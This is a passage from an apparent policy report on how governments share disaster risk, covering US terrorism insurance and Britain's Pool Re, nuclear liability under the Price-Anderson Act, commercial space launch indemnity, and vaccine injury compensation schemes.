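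Some private insurers will evidently cover terrorism without federal support. In 2025 they sold 3,865 terrorism-only policies outside the programme, for about $212 million. These policies cost $54,731 on average, compared with $45,044 for the 13,792 terrorism-only policies inside the programme. But the office doesn't know how much cover the policies outside the programme provide, so the price difference may be a poor measure of the value of federal support.

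Better evidence comes from times when the programme has lapsed or nearly lapsed. BOMA International (2026), a lobby group for owners of commercial buildings, says that a two-week lapse around the start of 2015 caused technical loan defaults, slowed financing and put billions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities at risk. The group has an interest in making the lapse sound alarming, and two weeks is too short to show how private insurers would eventually have responded. Still, the Treasury also reports market fluctuations at such times, and some insurers have written clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if the programme expired partway through a policy.

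None of this shows how the programme would perform after a major attack. Nobody knows how long certification would take, or how quickly the Treasury would reimburse an insurer that was short of cash. Congress might not let the Treasury impose a surcharge on businesses during the recession that followed. It also might not enforce the $100 billion cap if doing so left thousands of policyholders with unpaid claims.

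The years without a claim are weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of a certified attack were 12% every year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of no attacks in 24 years. The true annual chance could therefore be anything from almost zero to more than one in ten. A single attack on the scale of September 11 would have used up most of the $64.1 billion in premiums, and the programme doesn't require insurers to set any of this money aside for a future attack.

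### Britain's Pool Re

Britain does set money aside. In 1993, during a bombing campaign by the Irish Republican Army, businesses in the major British cities could no longer insure their buildings. The insurance industry and the government responded with Pool Re, a reinsurer that its member insurers own. Members pay Pool Re for terrorism reinsurance. Pool Re builds up a fund and also pays the British Treasury an annual premium for an unlimited guarantee. Pool Re (2026) reports that a large attack on March 31, 2026 would have drawn on these layers in turn:

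| Layer, from the first loss upwards | Amount |
|---|---|
| Members' own retentions | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| Reinsurance from private companies | £2.75 billion |
| Rest of the fund | £6.99 billion |
| Past premiums to the British Treasury | £2.37 billion |
| British Treasury loan facility | Unlimited |

A catastrophe bond pays investors interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Pool Re issued another of these bonds in April 2026 and now has £200 million of cover from them.

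The layers below the loan facility add up to £13.1 billion, which Pool Re describes as capital that protects the taxpayer. This slightly overstates the protection, because the Treasury already holds £2.37 billion of it and would have to pay it out. Private money covers about the first £10.7 billion. The top layer is a loan rather than a permanent transfer of losses to the government.

Pool Re has a record of paying claims, unlike the US programme, under which no attack has ever been certified. It has paid £634 million for 13 certified events since 1993 and has never needed the guarantee. The British Treasury also certifies fairly small attacks, such as a March 2026 arson attack that burned three ambulances at a synagogue in north London and damaged the building. But Pool Re's total payments since 1993 are less than a tenth of its present fund, and it has never dealt with an attack that exhausted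 the fund.

Until April 2025, Pool Re's members passed individual risks to it. It now insures each member's whole portfolio against terrorism losses above a retention. Pool Re wants private insurers to take back as much risk as they can, and members' combined retentions have nearly doubled, from £275 million before the change to £536 million in April 2026. That is still far less than the $58.7 billion of combined deductibles in the United States, even allowing for the larger US economy. British insurers instead pay for much more of the risk together, through the fund.

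Pool Re has been much less successful at getting small firms to buy cover. Around 95% of small and medium-sized British businesses have no terrorism insurance. In the United States, larger insurers include it in about 90% of their package policies, which they sell mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. For years, British insurers have left terrorism out of their standard policies for small firms, and many owners don't realise they lack cover. Since April 2026, Pool Re has given a discount to members that include terrorism cover as standard at little or no extra cost.

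### Is free reinsurance a subsidy?

Supporters of the US design point to this wide availability. The American Bankers Association argues that lenders value the certainty and that the programme has helped the country avoid a shortage of commercial credit (*House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The government also does not have to build up and invest a fund, or protect it from politicians who want to spend it on something else. Businesses keep the money unless an attack happens.

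A fund can earn money between attacks, which weakens the argument about an idle fund. Pool Re's investments returned 6.9% in the year to March 2026, and it paid its members £597 million in dividends between 2016 and 2025. Still, no fund of realistic size seems able to pay for the worst attacks. After more than 30 years, the money available for claims before Pool Re draws on its government loan facility is far less than the insured losses of September 11.

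Critics of the US programme say that insurers get reinsurance for nothing. After a medium-sized attack, the 140% recoupment more than repays the government, but the surcharge is still a very low price for the protection. Suppose an attack like the one in Ashburn happened once every 50 years. The Treasury would pay out $4.85 billion, then recover that amount plus about $1.94 billion. Spread over 50 years, the extra would equal a fee of about $39 million a year, or 0.8% of the money at risk, and it would also have to cover interest on the outlay. Private investors who wanted 5% a year for putting the same money at risk would earn that only if such attacks came every eight years.

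The government may not get its money back after the largest attacks. If the $90 billion attack above happened once a century and the Treasury recovered only what it had to, taxpayers would lose about $280 million a year on average, after counting the extra 40% it would collect on the part it recovered. Nobody knows how often such attacks will happen, so neither calculation measures the size of the subsidy. Together, though, they show that the subsidy comes mainly from the worst attacks and from the free use of the government's ability to borrow.

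If insurers compete on price, they should pass much of the benefit on to their customers, and the low prices and free cover suggest that they do. The surcharge is less fair because the Treasury would collect it from people who had little to do with the risk, including businesses that refused terrorism cover. A fee charged in advance could fall on the insurers that use the programme and be higher for a skyscraper than for a farm. It could also give owners a reason to reduce their risk, if it reflected what they had done to protect the building.

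The best argument against such a fee is that customers might drop the cover. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, says cost has historically been the main obstacle to including terrorism in small firms' policies. But the structure of British policies also affects take-up, and the United States could keep requiring insurers to offer cover while charging them for the federal layer. A modest fee therefore seems worth trying, though the right price would be hard to set with so little data on the risk.

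Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that a House committee rejected an amendment by 49 votes to 2 in January 2026. The amendment would have raised the trigger to $250 million, cut the federal share to 70%, shortened the renewal to five years and commissioned a study of an annual fee for insurers. A 70% federal share would have moved about $600 million of the Ashburn loss from the government to insurers and their reinsurers.

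Insurers say larger changes could cause some of them to leave the market. The mutual insurers' association told the Treasury that much higher thresholds or deductibles would turn terrorism cover into a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers. This is plausible for companies that insure a few big buildings. However, the Federal Insurance Office saw no market disruption from the changes Congress made in 2015, which gradually shifted risk to the private sector.

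### The renewal bill in December 2026

Both chambers of Congress have voted to extend the programme for seven years, to the end of 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026, and the Senate passed a different one by unanimous consent on September 28. Hemenway (2026) explains in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that lawmakers must now adopt one of the two bills or agree on a compromise. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the bills differ on key thresholds. No report of an agreement had appeared by early December.

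The House bill keeps the current deductible, trigger and federal share, and mainly changes certification. From 2029 it would raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Flood, presents the increase as an adjustment for inflation (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). Because the government pays nothing until industry losses reach $200 million, the higher minimum will rarely save taxpayers money, though Flood has said the bill should protect them.

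The rules on timing matter more, because an insurer can't claim federal money until the Secretary makes a decision. In the version Hermann describes, the Treasury would have had 30 days after an attack to announce that it was considering certification, and another 90 days to decide. The House later loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request, APPA reports. Under the bill that passed, the 30 days start only when the Treasury begins the process, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. That deadline therefore wouldn't apply if the Secretary never began the process.

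As introduced in April, the Senate bill changed only the expiry date. Senators have also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which could get it into law faster.

The present bills have little time left, because any bill that has not become law when a new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, must start again, as The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained* notes. Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections. The programme has had support from both parties, so a new bill would probably pass too, and the existing law would remain in force for most of another year.

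The delay will affect insurers before then, because most commercial policies last a year, and one that starts in February 2027 will still be running when the programme expires. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, has told the Treasury that if Congress has not renewed the programme, insurers will begin excluding terrorism from policies that start after January 1, 2027.

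## How do nuclear power and space launch divide the cost of a disaster?

The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, puts much of the cost of a nuclear accident on the owners of other reactors. Each owner is committed in advance to pay up to a fixed amount if any large reactor in the country has a serious accident. The act also caps what victims can claim. After a terrorist attack, by contrast, a business as unconnected as a restaurant could have to help repay federal money that went to an insurer it has never dealt with. The law on commercial space launch is closer to a federal backstop, because it provides for the government to pay claims above the launch company's insurance, although Congress still has to approve the money.

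### How the federal share of nuclear risk disappeared

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to give accident victims a source of compensation and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of nuclear power. Insurers could offer only $60 million of cover. The government promised another $500 million as an indemnity, and the Act capped total liability at the combined $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) traces this history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

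By 1975 private insurance had grown to $125 million and the federal share had shrunk to $435 million, according to a memo on that year's bill in the Ford Library. Congress then required the owners of large reactors to fund a second layer of cover through retrospective premiums, which they all owe only if one of their reactors has an accident. Each new reactor enlarged this layer, and each increase in private cover reduced the federal share. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the private layers together passed $560 million and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended.

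The terrorism programme, which Congress also meant to be temporary, has no exit like this.

The old arrangement still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts, about a tenth the size of a typical large one. The government indemnifies their owners for up to $500 million above their insurance, and liability is normally capped at $560 million. Most of these are research reactors today, but some companies are designing very small commercial ones. A $2 billion accident at one of those would leave victims $1.44 billion short, even after the federal payment.

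### Who pays first

The owner of a large nuclear plant must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million per site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers and reinsurers, provides all of it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The pool's members share the risk because there are too few reactors for one insurer to count on losses averaging out, and a single accident could ruin it. The pool has offered cover continuously for over 60 years, and in 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

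All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. This helps the pool's members, who know they will not also face claims on thousands of home insurance policies near the plant. But people who live near the plant cannot insure their homes against an accident, so they depend on the Act.

If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this layer totals about $15 billion. Owners with perfect safety records pay the same amount per reactor as the owner whose reactor had the accident, so they have a reason to watch each other. They do this partly through their own safety institute.

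The Act channels claims towards this money, which covers the operator and other companies that might be liable, such as the supplier of a faulty valve. For the most serious accidents, the U.S. Code also allows the NRC to make the operator and its insurers waive in advance the defence that nobody was at fault. One federal court hears all the cases. Victims must still show that the accident caused their injuries, which would be hard for somebody who developed cancer 20 years later.

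### Does the government have to pay the rest?

Some descriptions of the Price-Anderson Act imply that the federal government must pay victims when damages exceed the nuclear industry's liability limit. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Nuclear Power Subsidies*, taxpayers cover everything above that limit. The Congressional Research Service (2018) wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "indemnifies (protects)" reactor owners against awards above the limit, which a reader could easily take for a promise to pay victims.

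There is no such promise for large commercial reactors. The Act limits the combined liability of the operator and everyone else it protects to the two private layers plus a small surcharge. Once that money runs out, victims have no further claim against any of those parties, and the government does not automatically owe anything.

The Act instead commits Congress, after an accident, to "thoroughly review" what happened and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the unpaid damage, at least one compensation plan, and suggestions for raising the money, which could include a tax on the nuclear industry. The Senate can consider a plan under a fast procedure that limits debate on the resolution to ten hours, but senators can vote against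 the plan or change the procedure. The Act sets no similar timetable for the House.

Large reactors therefore have no federal backstop that legally commits the government to pay, which matters to anyone who proposes the Act as a model for AI. Congress would probably approve some money, since it could hardly ignore thousands of displaced families. But until it did, nobody would know how much it would pay, when, or to whom. In the OECD's terms, the top layer is public compensation rather than insurance.

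The confusion may arise partly because the Act does contain federal indemnities. One covers small reactors, and another requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its nuclear contractors for up to $10 billion, adjusted for inflation.

### A $20 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a large reactor causes $20 billion of damage to the public.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.50 billion | The plant's liability insurers |
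| Second | $15.01 billion | Owners of 95 reactors, at $158 million each |
| Surcharge of 5% | $0.75 billion | The same owners, at $7.9 million per reactor |
| Remainder | $3.74 billion | The victims, unless Congress votes to help |

The private money covers $16.26 billion, or about 81 cents of each dollar of damage. An international convention could provide up to about $57 million more, which is less than one cent per dollar.

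Much of the $16.26 billion would arrive slowly because the statute also caps the annual payment for each reactor at a little under a sixth of the full retrospective premium, or about $25 million today. The industry could therefore raise roughly $2.35 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay its whole share. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners would repay with interest, so even the layer that the industry funds could depend on a quick vote in Congress.

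The court would also have to ration the money. If it found that claims might exceed the cap, it could allow payments above 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, only if they followed a plan for dividing the rest or were unlikely to interfere with one. That plan must set aside money for illnesses that doctors might not discover for years. This is fairer than paying whoever sues first, but a family that had lost its house might wait a long time for the full amount.

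The industry layer also depends on owners being able to pay. A company with 20 reactors would owe nearly $3.2 billion, just when regulators might be closing plants of the same design. If an owner is in financial trouble, the NRC can spread the payments over a longer period. It can also guarantee the payments and take a claim on the plant and its revenues in return.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

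The scheme's only large test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance was already in place when the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and some families sent back several thousand dollars in total. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

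The accident cost the pool about $71 million. Arceneaux and colleagues divide this into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses, so about 40% of the money did not go to victims. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The total was well within the first layer, and no accident since has reached the second layer.

Insurers got cash to evacuees within days of the Three Mile Island accident. But the accident had no detectable health effects, so it is weak evidence of how insurers would handle a disaster. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the pool paid. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for such clean-ups, which they buy from a mutual insurer.

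The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which followed an earthquake and tsunami, caused more than $200 billion in damage. The Price-Anderson layers would cover about 8% of that. Arceneaux and colleagues consider a similar accident unlikely in the United States, where the NRC ordered safety improvements after Fukushima, but they accept that a rare accident could exceed the available coverage.

### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

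The cap saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against the largest accidents. Nobody sells that insurance, so economists have to estimate its price, and their estimates depend mainly on how often they expect a disaster. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* puts this subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. The office took accident probabilities from a 1990 NRC study that included the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from a 1982 study of a possible release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million, and concluded that an accident causing $500 billion of damage would occur three times in 100 million years.

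These numbers are inconsistent, because an accident of that size and frequency would cost an average of $15,000 a year, one-fortieth of the office's estimate. To reach $600,000, the accident would have to happen about once every 830,000 years. The office cites a similar rate elsewhere, of at most one fire in a million years that kills more than 1,000 people, so the mistake may be in the stated odds rather than the $600,000. The office also calculated that if its estimate were ten times too low, a fair premium of $6 million a year would still raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by only about 1%.

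Another estimate of the subsidy is about $2.3 million per reactor per year. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes this number to argue that the subsidy matters little. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that ran 90% of the time and sold its power at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price the blog gives for 2006, would earn about $670 million a year. The subsidy would be about 0.3% of that.

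These estimates depend heavily on how often an accident that damages a reactor's core also does serious harm outside the plant. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of a core-damage accident at 5% over ten years, apparently for the whole US fleet. Most such accidents might do little harm outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island. By a rough calculation, if one in ten did $200 billion of damage, the losses above the cap would average about $970,000 per reactor per year. The average would be $4.8 million if half of them did, and less than $100,000 if only one in a hundred did. There have been too few core-damage accidents to tell which share is right.

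All these figures are average losses, and an insurer would charge more than the average because it would need so much capital to cover a bad year. For the first $500 million, the pool charges a one-reactor site about 0.22% of the maximum payout. Even at a hundredth of that rate, covering the remaining $184 billion of a Fukushima-sized loss would cost about $4 million a year. If the subsidy is defined as what owners save by not buying full cover, a few million dollars per reactor seems more plausible than $600,000.

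Unless Congress votes to compensate the people who live near the plant, they provide the subsidy instead of the Treasury, by bearing a risk that nobody pays them for.

### Commercial space launch

A rocket that veers off course can hit people who have nothing to do with the launch. Under two treaties, from 1967 and 1972, the country that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object does to other countries, so the US government could owe foreign victims money regardless of US law. This was one reason Congress set up a scheme for sharing launch liability in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). Congress also wanted to encourage a young industry.

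The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each one. This is the largest loss from injury and property damage that the FAA can reasonably expect the launch to cause, leaving out accidents it considers too unlikely. The company must insure itself for this amount or show that it could pay. It never has to cover more than $500 million for harm to the public and $100 million for damage to government property, and these limits are lower if the world's insurers will not sell that much coverage at a reasonable price.

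If successful claims by the public exceed the required insurance, the U.S. Code provides for the government to pay the excess, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (roughly $4 billion today). The government cannot pay for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct. It can pay some claims that the company's policy excludes, if the exclusion is a usual one.

The government pays only what Congress has appropriated in advance or approves in a compensation plan after the accident. As with nuclear power, the President has 90 days to propose a plan. The law limits a plan to $1.5 billion per accident, with no provision for adjusting that limit for inflation, so Congress might have to pass separate legislation to pay the full $4 billion.

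Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss at $200 million and a rocket does $5 billion of damage in a city. The company's insurers pay the first $200 million, and the government pays up to about $4 billion if Congress agrees. The launch law, unlike the Price-Anderson Act, does not cap liability, so the company is liable for the remaining $800 million or so, though victims would get only as much of that as the company could pay.

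The scheme also stops the participants from suing each other. Each launch company, customer and contractor must sign a agreement, called a cross-waiver, to bear its own losses and those of its employees. If a rocket explodes with a customer's satellite on board, the customer cannot sue the launch company for the loss. This avoids years of argument over blame and reserves the liability insurance for members of the public, who did not choose to take part.

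The government also joins these waivers, for damage to its own property above the required insurance. If a launch destroyed a $400 million federal facility and the company carried the maximum $100 million of coverage, taxpayers would bear the other $300 million, even if Congress never voted to compensate victims.

The federal government does not appear to have paid a claim under the scheme. An official of the Aerospace Industries Association said in 2004 that no US commercial launch had ever failed catastrophically, according to Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004). Most of the industry's experience has come since then. The FAA licensed about 676 launches and re-entries between 1989 and 2023, nearly half of them in the last five years of that period. Even if none of them led to a large claim, the chance of one could still be as high as one in 225 per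 operation. At the 2023 rate of 113 operations a year, that would mean a large claim every two years on average. The true risk is probably much lower, but the record alone cannot prove that.

Congress has extended the indemnity many times, sometimes for only a year. It was due to expire in September 2025, but lawmakers used the annual defence bill to extend it to September 2028, as SpaceNews reported in December 2024.

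### Should the law limit what companies pay?

Supporters of these schemes argue that companies would not invest without them. The aerospace association's official told Satellite News that the launch industry "would probably wither" without some sharing of risk. When Congress renewed the launch indemnity in 2015, the satellite industry's trade association called it necessary for US companies to compete abroad, according to Via Satellite's *SIA Praises Congress for Extending Commercial Space Launch Indemnification* (2015). Both associations represent companies that benefit from the indemnity. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 1988, because US companies carried out nearly 60% of the world's launches in 2024, and SpaceX accounts for about five in six US launches.

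The small subsidy estimates for nuclear power are a problem for the cap's defenders. If full insurance would raise the cost of electricity by 1% or less, the cap can hardly be what makes a reactor worth building. If investors would stay away without it, the protection must be worth much more to them than $600,000 a year. Defenders can reasonably reply that investors worry about ruin rather than the average cost, and that nobody sells full cover at any price. But a company's investors can already lose no more than they put in. The cap protects the rest of the owner's business, which matters most when a large utility owns the plant.

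The argument based on compensation is stronger. Suppose the owner of the plant in the $20 billion accident had $5 billion in assets and insurance. Under ordinary liability law, victims could recover at most $5 billion, and only after proving that somebody was at fault. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they would get $16.26 billion. If the owner had $30 billion, victims could recover the full $20 billion under ordinary law, which is $3.74 billion more than the Act's cap allows. The Act therefore helps victims most when the owner can pay little, and can reduce their compensation when the owner could pay more than the cap.

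However, the benefit comes from compulsory insurance and the industry layer, and neither strictly requires a cap on the liability of the operator that caused the accident. Congress could keep both layers and make that operator liable for any damage beyond them, as it does with launch companies for damage above the federal ceiling. Other reactor owners would still know the most they could owe for another operator's accident.

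The main objection is that companies keep the profits while other people bear the largest losses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, argues that this makes reactors look cheaper than less risky sources of power. The group also points out that owners can get far more insurance for damage to their own plants than the industry says it can get for harm to the public. Similarly, the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up the site and $500 million for everyone outside it. This comparison leaves out the $15 billion industry layer, but it suggests that the first layer could be larger.

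The statute expressly preserves Congress's power to tax reactor owners after an accident to pay for losses above the cap, so the cap does not fully protect them. However, Congress would have to pass a new law to impose the tax, at a time when the industry was already paying billions.

New reactor designs could change both the risk and the number of owners who share it. For that reason, the NRC recommended in 2021 that Congress extend the Act for ten years rather than the usual 20, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended it for 40 years, to the end of 2065.

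## How has the government shared risk with vaccine makers?

The US government has an unusually strong reason to keep vaccine makers in business because vaccines, unlike reactors or rockets, are usually meant to prevent disasters. It orders vaccines that nobody else would buy, protects the makers from lawsuits, and runs funds for people injured by vaccines. It first took on the legal risk of a national vaccination campaign in 1976, hurriedly, because insurers had refused to cover it.

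### The 1976 swine flu programme

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most people had no immunity to it, and it resembled the virus of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole country by the end of November.

Insurers excluded the new swine flu vaccine from the four manufacturers' liability policies, although flu vaccine had a good record. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of Congress's audit office, states that companies distributed over 70 million doses between 1970 and 1975 and faced fewer than 20 claims, with no settlement above $26,000. Insurers were worried about groundless claims. One insurance official estimated that legal defence alone could cost $9.5 billion to $25 billion even if no claim had merit, or roughly $48 to $125 for each of the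 200 million planned doses. Courts had also held polio vaccine makers liable for failing to warn patients in public clinics, even though nobody had shown that the vaccine was made negligently.

Some members of Congress suspected the insurers of exploiting an emergency. Under pressure, the insurers proposed a pool. They found companies willing to cover the first $12.5 million of each manufacturer's losses, for high fees, but nobody would cover the next layer, according to *Legislation*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's history of the programme. The health department could not contract to cover the rest, because federal law forbids agencies to take on debts larger than Congress has approved. By late July, 100 million doses remained unbottled in vats.

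Then an unexplained lung disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Laboratories ruled out swine flu within days, but the scare had revived the stalled legislation, and President Ford signed it on August 12.

The law made the federal government the defendant in every injury claim. Claims followed the ordinary procedure for suing the government, which mostly rules out juries and limits lawyers' fees. The government could then sue a negligent manufacturer to recover what it had paid out. The manufacturers therefore arranged $230 million of cover against such suits. They insured the first $10 million themselves, and more than 60 insurers sold them the other $220 million for a premium of $8.65 million. The government paid for both parts as a production cost, so it financed the companies' protection against its own lawsuits. Staats expected the insurers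 to keep nearly all of the premium as profit.

The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then, more than 45 million people had been vaccinated. By December 1978, the government faced more than 3,000 claims totaling $3.16 billion and had paid 11 of them, for $36,600 in all, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*. By later accounts, the government eventually paid roughly $90 million, or about $2 for each person vaccinated.

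That is around 1% of the lowest estimate of defence costs, but it doesn't show that the insurers were wrong. They had expected ordinary lawsuits with juries and a campaign that reached everyone. Instead, the law changed the procedure, and less than a quarter of the population took the vaccine. The dispute was the main reason that the first deliveries slipped from July to October, so the country would have had no vaccine if swine flu had arrived in September.

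The government could have settled the question earlier. In January 1976, before the outbreak, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) proposed compensating people injured by recommended vaccines. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, an official in the Surgeon General's office sent the proposal back with a note saying "This is not a problem."

### A tax on every dose

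Congress created a permanent scheme in 1986. *Products in a Pandemic* attributes its design to the unlimited damages the government had risked ten years before. The more pressing fear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), was that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market and cause shortages. The size of the liability problem is less clear. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) found that few people had tried to measure it.

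The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program covers 16 kinds of vaccine, mostly those that the CDC recommends for all children or for pregnant women. A federal tax funds the program, at 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. The rate does not depend on a vaccine's safety record.

Suppose a pharmacist injects a flu vaccine too high in a woman's shoulder, and she develops lasting pain within 48 hours. She files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services instead of suing the manufacturer or the pharmacist. Shoulder injuries appear on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must begin. The law therefore presumes that the vaccine caused her injury, and she does not have to show that anyone was at fault. For an injury not on the table, she would have to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

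One of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides each vaccine injury claim. The federal compensation fund can pay for the claimant's medical costs, lost earnings, and pain, and it can usually pay her lawyer even if she loses. She gives up the right to sue if she accepts the award. She can reject it and go to court, but the law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects.

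By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 of them, about half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs it. That share is low partly because thousands of petitions failed after alleging that vaccines cause autism, a link that large studies have not found. Special masters dismissed 4,342 petitions in 2011 and 2012 alone. The share has been much higher recently. In *Report from the Department of Justice*, Pearlman (2025) counted 1,452 successful petitions out of 1,713 decided between June 2024 and November 2025, or about 85%.

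About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that a vaccine caused harm, so a payment does not prove that it did. HRSA describes the rate as roughly one person compensated per million doses, but its totals for 2006 to 2024 (11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses) give nearly two. At either rate, injuries serious enough to compensate are rare, and a small tax can pay for them. The tax on those doses would have raised at least $223 million a year, slightly more than the $207 million the fund paid out in the 2025 fiscal year.

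The fund has paid about $5.67 billion since 1988, including $650 million (11%) for lawyers' fees and costs. By comparison, expenses made up about 40% of what nuclear insurers paid after Three Mile Island. But the lawyers' share reached 31% in fiscal 2025, probably because the typical case has changed. Most petitioners are now adults with flu vaccine injuries, and the average award has fallen from $605,000 in 1990 to about $138,000. These figures exclude the cost of the special masters and the government's lawyers, which Congress funds separately.

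The programme is slow. Congress told special masters to decide each case within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. The number of new petitions rose 62% between 2015 and 2025, and the law still allows only eight special masters.

Delay weakens the protection for manufacturers, because a petitioner who has waited 240 days can withdraw and sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that hundreds of people have sued Merck over its Gardasil vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), and that one lawyer had filed and withdrawn about 320 petitions. Withdrawals count as dismissals, which seems to have lowered the compensation rate for HPV vaccines. The fund compensated only 25% of decided HPV vaccine petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, compared with 86% of those for flu vaccines.

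### Immunity in an emergency

The 1986 scheme is a poor fit for a new vaccine in an emergency, because Congress must first tax the vaccine and officials must add it to the table. Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act in 2005, three years after it limited the liability of companies that sell certified security products. The act lets the health secretary declare an emergency and give legal immunity to those who make, distribute or administer "countermeasures", such as vaccines, drugs, tests and masks. The only exception is for wilful misconduct, so a company that was merely careless cannot be made to pay.

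Injured people can instead apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. For COVID-19 vaccines, this arrangement runs to the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025).

| | Routine vaccines | Emergency countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Taxpayers |
| Time limit for injuries | Generally three years from the first symptom | Generally one year from vaccination |
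| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to the courts | HRSA, with no court review |
| Pain and suffering | Yes | No |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims paid | 13,310 (50%) | 90 (1.1%) |

The second column of results comes from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), which runs to June 1, 2026. HRSA had found another 59 claims eligible but had not paid them, in some cases because the claimants had no expenses that the programme covers. The 60 people paid for COVID-19 injuries received $7.45 million in total, according to Rohde's *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026). About one person was paid for every 4 million Americans vaccinated.

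The gap between 50% and 1.1% exaggerates how much harder it is to prove an injury. HRSA rejected 3,081 claims because the medical records never arrived, and 2,673 because they were filed too late. A programme that paid for lawyers would probably reject fewer claims for these reasons and receive fewer hopeless ones. Of the claims HRSA judged on the evidence, it accepted 149 and rejected 1,682, a success rate of 8%. That is still far below the routine programme's rate. One reason is the standard of proof. HRSA requires "compelling, reliable, valid" scientific evidence that the product directly caused the injury, and such evidence may not exist for a vaccine only a few months old.

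The programme was also tiny when the pandemic began. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reports that it received 491 claims in its first decade and then more than 13,000 over COVID-19. Almost half of all claims were still pending in June 2026.

In the OECD's terms, the routine programme is close to insurance, because users of vaccines pay in advance for a defined benefit. The emergency programme is closer to public compensation, and the compensation is meagre. It protects manufacturers more than the routine programme does, but injured people less. There is a case for giving manufacturers more protection, since a dispute like the one in 1976 could lead to many deaths during a real epidemic. It is harder to justify giving less to people who took a new vaccine at the government's urging than to people who took an established one.

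### Paying for a defence before anyone needs it

Legal protection makes a company more willing to sell a vaccine, but not to spend years developing one for a disease that may never spread. Few people would buy an anthrax vaccine in an ordinary year, and a company that waited for an outbreak before developing one would be too late.

Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004, tried to create a market for defences against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years, which the health department could use to promise to buy products before regulators had approved them. The government paid little or nothing until delivery. Its first big contract under the program offered VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had trouble with the vaccine, missed a deadline for starting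 a clinical trial, and lost the contract in December 2006. The government avoided paying for the failed vaccine but did not get the doses it had ordered.

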